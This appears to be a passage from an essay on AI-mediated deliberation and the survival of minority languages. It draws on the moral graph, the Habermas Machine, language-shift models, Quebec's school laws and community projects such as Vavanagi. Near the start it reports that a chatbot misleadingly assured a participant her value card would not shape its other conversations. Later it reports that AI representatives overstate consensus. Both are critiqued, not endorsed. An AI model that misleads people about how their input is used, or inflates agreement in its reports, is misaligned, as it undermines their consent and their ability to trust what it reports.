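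The interview can also turn a shared value into a personal one. Klingefjord and colleagues reproduce a chatbot's conversation with a participant who opposes abortion on religious grounds. She says the Bible keeps "me and other Christians" on the right path, and the chatbot offers her a card about helping users follow their own religious beliefs. She objects that she could not encourage anybody to follow a false religion. The chatbot replies that the card is "specific to your personal values" and would not guide its conversations with everyone. She then accepts it, but only for fellow Christians.

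The chatbot's assurance was misleading, because the graph is supposed to guide a model that talks to everybody. The top value in that part of the graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", emphasises each person's conscience and relationship with their faith. This changes the position of someone who believes that scripture has authority over all believers, and it leaves out what the members of a congregation do together, though it may be a sensible policy for an assistant with users of many religions.

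Individual judgments also decide which values win. The software chose stories close to each participant's own card, so speakers would be more likely than other people to judge stories about languages. That gives them some protection, but a majority still decides each arrow. In about 4% of cases, people disagreed and no further value reconciled them, so the researchers made no recommendation. They admit that the method cannot resolve conflicts in which one side has to lose. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, which may have swayed the judgments.

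Participants liked the process, and 89% thought their value had been placed fairly. When Klingefjord and colleagues published their results, they had not finished training a model on a moral graph, so the graph's effect on an assistant was unknown. Edelman has since included the graph in the wider proposal for thick models of value.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts statements that a small group can endorse together, whereas Polis and the moral graph never require a group to agree on a text. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, typically in groups of five, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

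Each person first writes a short opinion in private. A language model turns the opinions into many possible group statements, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings using a voting rule that prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote. The members then rank the leading statements themselves, and the same rule picks a winner. They criticise the winner in private, the system writes revised versions based on their criticisms, and the members vote again. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

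Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants working for a bonus, not professionals. Participants also preferred the revised statement to the original in about two-thirds of cases. Groups became less divided, as the gap between the shares of members on either side of a question grew by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the proportion in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Reading one another's written opinions without a group statement had no such effect.

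People in the minority had some influence on the text. They made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the revised one. Opinions still tended to move towards the majority, which grew in 29–32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20–26%. The final statement is also still chosen by counting individual rankings, each with equal weight.

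None of these discussions was about maintaining a shared practice. The closest topic was national pride. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, support for encouraging it rose from 42% to 57%, though the statistical evidence for that shift was marginal. National pride also differs from a shared practice because a person can feel it alone.

The group statements are often in the first person plural, which recalls Taylor's claim that some goods exist "for us". But the two strangers on the train in Taylor's example speak to each other, while the members of these groups communicate only through the machine. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) says that communicating this way frees people from social pressure but may sacrifice trust, empathy and reciprocity. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly argues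 that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation.

A joint statement could still help with goods that depend on what people expect of one another. If Marta and Ion each learned that the other had endorsed "We would rather meet on Tuesdays", both would have a reason to turn up, which a private survey would not give them. The experiments ended once the groups had their statements, so they do not show whether people act on such statements.

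*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) points out that deliberation favours people who express themselves well, and that language models can lower linguistic barriers but also introduce bias. Tessler and colleagues warn that the reward model may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who are most comfortable in non-standard English or another language. If a village used a language model to discuss its own language, and did so in the majority language, it would also lose an occasion to speak its own.

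### Larger groups and AI representatives

As groups grow, a system that seeks endorsement may produce bland statements. Everyone in a village might endorse "We value our heritage" without intending to speak the language more often. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a deeper objection by Volpe, who argues that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply in part that a group statement can also describe disagreements. They regard the machine's statements as proposals for people to accept or reject, not binding policies.

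They also suggest dividing large groups. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, agree on a statement at each table, and then combine the statements ten at a time. The seating plan would matter a lot to a minority. If 100 of the residents spoke the minority language and the organisers seated everyone at random, about a third of the tables would have no speaker, and almost none would have a majority of speakers. The language could disappear from most statements in the first round. If the speakers instead had ten tables of their own, their joint position would reach the last round as one of ten.

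Dissenters may also need help within a group. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 Koreans in groups of three senior members and one junior. Juniors participated more when an AI passed on their messages, but they felt less safe and less satisfied because the seniors discounted messages that seemed to come from a machine. Juniors were more satisfied when the AI raised its own objections. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), which covers the same two kinds of help, concludes that dissenters need to keep ownership of what they say.

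*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and delegates the deliberation to AI representatives, because people have limited time to follow and contribute to a discussion as it develops. Consulting a whole community would then take less of people's time, but the representatives might agree too easily. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), language models that replayed human discussions of a reasoning problem reached more consensus than the people had. The simulated participants almost never stayed silent, although some people do. That task had little to do with values, but the same tendency would be a serious problem for a shared language. If the representatives reported that the whole village wanted to use the language on Tuesdays when half of it did not intend to, speakers who relied on the report could find too few people to talk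 to.

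## Evidence from minority-language communities

People were losing languages long before AI assistants existed, and many would have preferred to keep them. Their experience can help test an assumption behind the example of the language that needed sixty speakers, that separate, sensible choices can add up to a result the same people would reject.

### How separate choices can end a language

An influential mathematical account of language loss comes from Abrams and Strogatz (2003), in *Modelling the dynamics of language death*. They imagine a population in which everybody speaks either language X or language Y, and anybody may meet anybody else. Two things draw people to a language: how many others speak it, and its status, meaning the social and economic opportunities it offers. If $x$ is the share of people who speak X, $y = 1-x$ is the share who speak Y, and $s$ is the status of X on a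 scale from 0 to 1, the share speaking X changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = c\left[\,y\,x^{a}s \;-\; x\,y^{a}(1-s)\right]$$

The first term represents people switching to X and the second people leaving it. The constant $c$ sets the overall speed of switching, and $a$ sets how strongly people respond to numbers of speakers. Abrams and Strogatz fitted the model to records from 42 regions of Peru, Bolivia, Scotland, Wales, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine, and found that $a$ averaged about 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.25. At that value, doubling a language's speakers makes each speaker of the other language about 2.5 times as likely to switch to it. Each person who leaves a language therefore gives the remaining speakers more reason to leave.

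Whenever $a$ is greater than 1, one language eventually takes over. Setting the rate of change to zero gives the tipping point for X:

$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)^{1/(a-1)}$$

If the two languages have equal status, X survives if more than half the population speaks it. If X's status is 0.4 and $a$ is 1.31, X needs about 79%. In the model, a language with that status that 70% of people speak would die out even if nobody disliked it.

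The fitted curves match the decline of Scottish Gaelic, Welsh and Quechua fairly well, but they don't show what the speakers wanted. The model has no term for whether people care if a language survives, so it would give the same curve for a community that mourned its language as for one that was glad to be rid of it.

### Bilinguals, borders and coercion

The model also implies that two languages can never coexist stably, although bilingual societies exist. Abrams and Strogatz answer that in most such countries the two groups lived largely apart until recently. In *Language extinction and linguistic fronts*, Isern and Fort (2014) point out that some of the model's fits imply events that never happened. The curve for Huánuco in Peru implies that Spanish speakers would have switched to Quechua wherever more than about 75% of people spoke it, and the curve for Wales implies that Welsh would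 settle permanently at about 3% of the population. Isern and Fort propose a simpler model in which people move only towards the high-status language, because speakers of that language almost never learn the other one. The minority language always disappears in their model too, unless something outside the model, such as an effective language policy, changes the conditions.

The original model also has no bilingual people. *Importance of interlinguistic similarity and stable bilingualism when two languages compete* (2010) describes an extension that adds them, along with a parameter for how easy it is to be bilingual in the two languages. *Bayesian parametric estimation shows the effects of social prestige and bilingualism* (2025) estimates the rate at which people who spoke only Welsh gave way to people who spoke only English in Wales between 1901 and 2001. The rate is 0.21 in a model with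 bilinguals and about 10 in a model without them, which suggests that bilinguals slowed the shift. However, *Capturing the diversity of multilingual societies* (2021) reports that in one standard model with bilinguals, both languages survive only if $a$ is below 1, and under a narrower range of conditions than in the original model.

People who can speak a minority language also don't always use it. Schools in the Basque Country, Ireland and Wales produce a steady flow of new bilinguals, yet Uriarte and Sperlich (2021), in *A behavioural model of minority language shift*, observe that use of the minority language is falling. They model each conversation as a game in which bilinguals choose a language. If a fifth of a town speaks the minority language and people meet at random, everyone present speaks it in only 4% of meetings between two people and 0.16% of meetings between four. One person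 who doesn't understand the language is often enough to make a whole group switch, so the number of speakers can greatly overstate the opportunities to speak it. The language may therefore decline as a participatory good well before its number of speakers falls.

A more basic objection to explaining language loss by choice is that somebody else may have set the terms of the choice. Global Voices' *Four villages in Tibet have a lot to tell us about AI* (2024) argues that speakers of endangered languages usually cannot improve their position because political institutions exclude them and states violate their rights. Hawaiian was once outlawed. Koc's *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Language Preservation* (2025) cites research linking greater endangerment to denser roads and more years of schooling, while contact with other languages was not in itself a main cause.

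This objection limits what the mathematics can explain, since a single number for status covers both a well-paid job in the majority language and a punishment for using the minority one. It also affects how we should interpret people's preferences. A parent who chooses the majority language because officials ignore the minority one is choosing sensibly, but a developer who learned from that choice would be learning partly from the officials' behaviour.

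### Quebec's language laws and the public-good argument

In the 1960s, parents in Montreal could choose between French and English public schools. Patten (2018), in *Protecting Vulnerable Languages*, recounts that French speakers made up more than 60% of the city's population, but about 90% of children whose parents were native speakers of neither language went to English schools. The French-speaking birth rate was also falling, and many people feared that French would become a minority language in the city. In the 1970s, Quebec passed Bills 22 and 101, which required most children of parents with other native languages to attend French schools. The province also requires French-speaking families to use French schools, which is harder to explain because it restricts the people whose language the law protects.

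Patten calls his explanation the public good argument. Suppose French-speaking parents want their language to flourish and their children to have the advantages of an English education. One family's decision makes no perceptible difference to the future of French. The table shows how such parents would rank the four possible outcomes.

| | French flourishes | French declines |
|---|---|---|
| **Own children in English school** | 1st choice | 3rd choice |
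| **Own children in French school** | 2nd choice | 4th choice |

Each family does better by choosing the English school, whether or not French survives. But if nearly all of them do, French declines and they get their third choice, whereas a rule requiring everyone to choose the French school would have given them their second. Strong attachment to French doesn't remove the problem, because even a devoted speaker can see that one more child in a French school won't save the language.

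Patten admits that this analysis may hold better in theory than in practice. Only about 3% of Montreal's French-speaking children attended English schools in the 1960s and early 1970s. He suggests that the advantages of English may not yet have been obvious to many parents, but leaves the question open. So Quebec shows that a government can act on the argument, but it is much weaker evidence that French speakers faced the dilemma.

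The argument also assumes all the parents have the same priorities. A French-speaking mother who cares more about her children's English than about the future of French would swap the second and third choices, and the law would leave her worse off. This is the main objection to such laws, and Patten takes it seriously. He thinks justice generally requires a state to treat its languages equally, but not to guarantee that any of them survives. A government that wants to do more has to justify the burden it places on people who don't share its aim.

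He weighs two principles. The first, which John Rawls took from the economist Knut Wicksell, allows the state to provide an optional public good only if nearly everyone who pays for it agrees. Quebec could satisfy this principle by exempting any family that said it did not value French enough. But parents who did value French could also claim the exemption and rely on other families to keep the language going. The second principle, from Ronald Dworkin, allows the state to restrict choice to correct for this kind of free-riding. Without a correction, people willing to do their share have to do more than is fair, to make up for others who want the same thing but won't contribute.

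As a compromise, Patten asks how much free-riding is likely, how much it adds to the burden on willing contributors, how many people place little value on the good, and how much a rule would burden them. On this basis he defends the requirement for French-speaking families, who have strongly supported it. He would not extend it to English speakers, because they are not free-riding on French and would lose a great deal.

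A developer that made an assistant answer bilingual users in the minority language by default would impose a far smaller burden than a school law does, since anyone could switch back by asking. That makes the default easier to justify to people who don't want it. But users who want the language to survive could also switch when they find the majority language more convenient, so a default would do much less than a school law to solve the problem Patten describes.

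### What AI has changed so far

AI has already affected small languages on Wikipedia, which has editions in more than 340 languages. Anyone with a translation tool can fill a small edition quickly. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports that volunteers working on four African-language editions estimated that between 40% and 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. These estimates, which are not a systematic count, show damage to public writing in these languages, as bad text crowds out good. They don't measure whether people speak the languages less as a result.

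The damage could spread if developers train models on those articles and people then use the models to write more of them. Chang (2026), in *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, cites an experiment in which models trained repeatedly on machine-written text produced less and less varied language. Chang, writing about Hakka, a minority language in Taiwan, presents a similar feedback loop in a real community as a possibility for researchers to test.

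Researchers have measured gaps in quality most clearly in speech recognition. Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, cite a test in which five major systems made far more errors with African American speakers than with White ones. They also criticise the usual measure, word error rate, because it treats every wrong word as equally serious. In Yoruba, a change of tone can turn one word into another, so a transcript that gets the consonants and vowels right can still lose the meaning.

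Much of the evidence on written assistants comes from user reports. In *I Would Never Trust Anything Western*, Mhasakar, Baker-Ramos and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15 educators and interviewed four at Hawaiian public schools with Hawaiian-language immersion programmes. One teacher had found AI translation into Hawaiian inaccurate, except from Google's Gemini, and colleagues had to revise the output by hand. Another found it odd that she had to ask separately for a Hawaiian point of view, as though someone might want the language "from a Western perspective".

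Chang proposes that poor AI performance in a minority language makes bilingual people switch to another language even when they can and would like to use the minority one, and calls this convenience-driven displacement. This may explain why the students from Curaçao and Aruba preferred English with AI, but they could also have preferred it because they had learned about computers in English. The paper offers the idea as a proposition for future studies, which would have to account for people's proficiency, the task and their earlier habits.

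Preference training is only one of several possible causes of this pattern. Some languages fall behind before anybody collects training data. According to *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, a white paper from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, more than 6,000 of the world's roughly 7,000 living languages lack support in mainstream devices, operating systems and applications. People who can't easily type their language produce little text for a model to learn from. Money matters too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which the performance of language technology followed the economic power of a language's speakers, not the complexity of its grammar.

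The closest evidence on preference training comes from a 2024 study by Ryan, Held and Yang, which Chang cites. They found that alignment training can create disparities between dialects of English and between the viewpoints of different countries. The later stages of training can therefore favour some speakers over others, but the study provides little evidence about Hakka or Hawaiian. None of this evidence isolates the effect of preference training on a minority language. Researchers could test that effect by giving the same bilingual prompts to one model before and after its preference training, and comparing how well and how often it writes in the minority language.

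### Te Hiku Media and Vavanagi

Some communities have responded by building their own technology. *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) cites the speech recognition system of Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, as one made both for and by Māori people. Koc reports that the system transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy and outperformed similar attempts by major international technology companies.

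Te Hiku Media's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, argues that Indigenous communities must govern their own digital data or risk "digital disenfranchisement". The organisation licenses its data as a caretaker, following the Māori principle of *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Decisions about outside use therefore rest with a Māori organisation rather than with individual contributors or companies that want the recordings. The licence does not by itself settle what should happen when Māori speakers disagree about a use.

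The Hula community in Papua New Guinea has a more detailed procedure. About 10,000 people speak Hula, and many keep in touch through a WhatsApp community with groups for interests such as canoe racing, church and language. Members of the language group were discussing how slow it was to translate the Bible and wondered whether AI could speed it up. *Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) describes the platform that a technically minded member then built with the help of AI coding assistants. Its technology has cost less than $20 in total.

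An administrator loads English sentences, and members of the language group translate them into Hula in writing, with recordings where appropriate. Four reviewers then check that each translation is clear, culturally appropriate and consistent with the rest. The reviewers already ran the WhatsApp group, so members already recognised their authority. If a reviewer objects to a translation, they leave a comment, and a translator or another reviewer submits a better version without a vote.

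The 77 translators have produced 12,124 sentence pairs, and finished one batch of 1,500 in three days. Reviewers approved 91% of sentences at the first attempt. That could mean translators and reviewers largely agree about good Hula, but the sentences are also short, with a median of eight words. Some translators asked to enter several Hula versions of one English sentence, which would preserve disagreements without making a reviewer resolve them.

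The project also addresses the free-rider problem in an unusual way. Members who have moved to the cities tend to use Hula less but have more money, and some pay between 10 and 100 kina into a prize fund. Villagers, who do most of the translating, earn 0.10 kina a sentence. At that rate the whole collection would have cost about 1,200 kina, which a few dozen voluntary contributions could cover. Keeping a language in daily use would be much harder to fund this way, because nobody can inspect and pay for each conversation.

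Olewale and colleagues devised a five-level scale of community involvement and rate Vavanagi at the highest level, because community members started it, designed it, run it and control its data. Olewale belongs to the community. So far the main product is a body of text, which the community plans to use for machine translation and speech recognition. That text adds to the public side of Hula. The effect on the participatory side is harder to judge. Translating together gives scattered members something to do in the language, but the reviewers noticed that teenagers in the village often speak Tok Pisin, the country's main lingua franca, among themselves, although they understand their parents' Hula.

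### The CARE principles

Olewale and colleagues connect their project with the CARE principles, four guidelines for data about Indigenous peoples. Collective benefit means the data should benefit the people as a whole. Authority to control means they decide who may collect and use it. Responsibility means anyone working with the data must answer to them for how it serves them, and ethics means putting their rights and well-being first at every stage, from collection to later reuse.

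In ordinary feedback collection, by contrast, a company hires a rater, the rater agrees to the terms, and the company owns the resulting judgments. Each speaker in the tax-letter case could freely consent to this arrangement. Under the CARE principles, a hundred such agreements would still not amount to the community's consent, for much the same reason that many philosophers assign rights over shared goods to groups. However, the principles do not specify who may speak for the community, which can be the most difficult question.

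### Auditing AI in Hawai'i's schools

Teachers on the Hawaiian island of O'ahu could not agree on an answer to this question. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 22 educators from two public elementary schools each attended one of four workshops on tools for checking AI output. Most of them already used AI in their teaching. Hawai'i requires its public schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture.

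Participants had seen chatbots make a range of errors. ChatGPT had mixed up two traditional stories about the demigod Māui, and a chatbot playing Captain Cook described his voyages as feats of navigation and omitted the harm they did. The researchers also showed participants a maths puzzle about picking pineapples. Most found it offensive because of plantations' role in colonisation, but some in one workshop saw no bias in it, a difference that averaging their ratings would hide.

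One group designed a tool that would show who wrote a source and who taught that person. Hawaiian stories and proverbs can have several legitimate interpretations, so there may be no single correct version to check an answer against. One participant explained that people decide whether to trust an interpretation by asking who taught the person giving it. Someone comparing two unsigned replies does not have this information.

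Zhao and colleagues combined the participants' ideas into a design for a browser extension. Teachers could flag a doubtful answer, look up what others had reported, and pass difficult cases to someone with more cultural expertise. The researchers recommend that people who disagree record their reasons and discuss them, and that the views of those with the closest connection to the culture carry more weight. The reports would stay on local computers, within a trusted community.

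But the participants did not agree about who should run it. One workshop favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to let each school decide. The study did not resolve this, and it produced a design rather than a working tool. The researchers had planned a general-purpose auditing tool for Hawai'i's teachers, but dropped the idea after hearing how much cultural knowledge depends on local relationships. They also think an audit should be able to end with a decision not to use AI.

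### Speech that a community wants left alone

Communities do not always want more accurate recognition. Cunningham and colleagues use the term *productive non-recognition* for cases in which people would prefer a system not to recognise or record certain speech, because of cultural protocol, privacy or a wish to avoid surveillance. They argue this in general terms and do not describe a particular community's decision. In a related example from the Hawai'i workshops, immersion teachers said they were afraid to put their own teaching materials online in case hostile people misused them.

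Collecting more individual feedback would not help a community keep a ceremony or song private, and could easily make it public. A developer must record a ceremony before asking raters which of two transcripts of it is better. Secrecy also depends on everyone, whereas a language can survive even if some speakers abandon it. One person with a phone can make a protected song public. If each of 100 people independently had a 1% chance of recording it, there would be a 63% chance that somebody did, so the group would probably fail even if almost everyone wanted the song kept private and acted accordingly.

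A community can protect such speech only with a rule that applies before anyone collects data. Cunningham and colleagues therefore want communities to help decide whether a speech system is used at all, what it must not process, and how long it may keep recordings. They would also let communities withdraw data they have contributed. These decisions set the group's shared boundaries, and a developer can't work them out by averaging what individual members are willing to have recorded.

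### Disagreement within communities and the limits of software

A community given control may still be divided. Chang notes that speakers may disagree over vocabulary, spelling, regional practices and which innovations are acceptable, and that Hakka has several varieties. An assistant could improve at Hakka on average while steering everyone towards one variety. A panel of recognised experts might not prevent this, because such panels can favour the dominant variety and people with better access to technology. Chang therefore wants systems to keep legitimate alternatives available and communities to have ways to contest and correct decisions, including those of their own representatives. This is a reasonable demand, but it fits poorly with a training method that produces one score for each reply.

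Chang also warns that AI cannot replace passing a language from one generation to the next. The paper cites research based on national surveys from 2004, 2011 and 2016 that linked the loss of Hakka to television, migration away from Hakka-speaking areas and marriage between Hakka and non-Hakka parents. Better software might give people more occasions to use Hakka, but it would not change whom they marry or where they can find work. Chang suggests judging such software by whether people keep using the language for real tasks after the novelty wears off, rather than by how much text the software generates.

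The Hula teenagers already understand the language and have fluent speakers at home. An assistant that spoke excellent Hula would give them one more listener, but they would still have to start speaking it to one another, and later to their own children.
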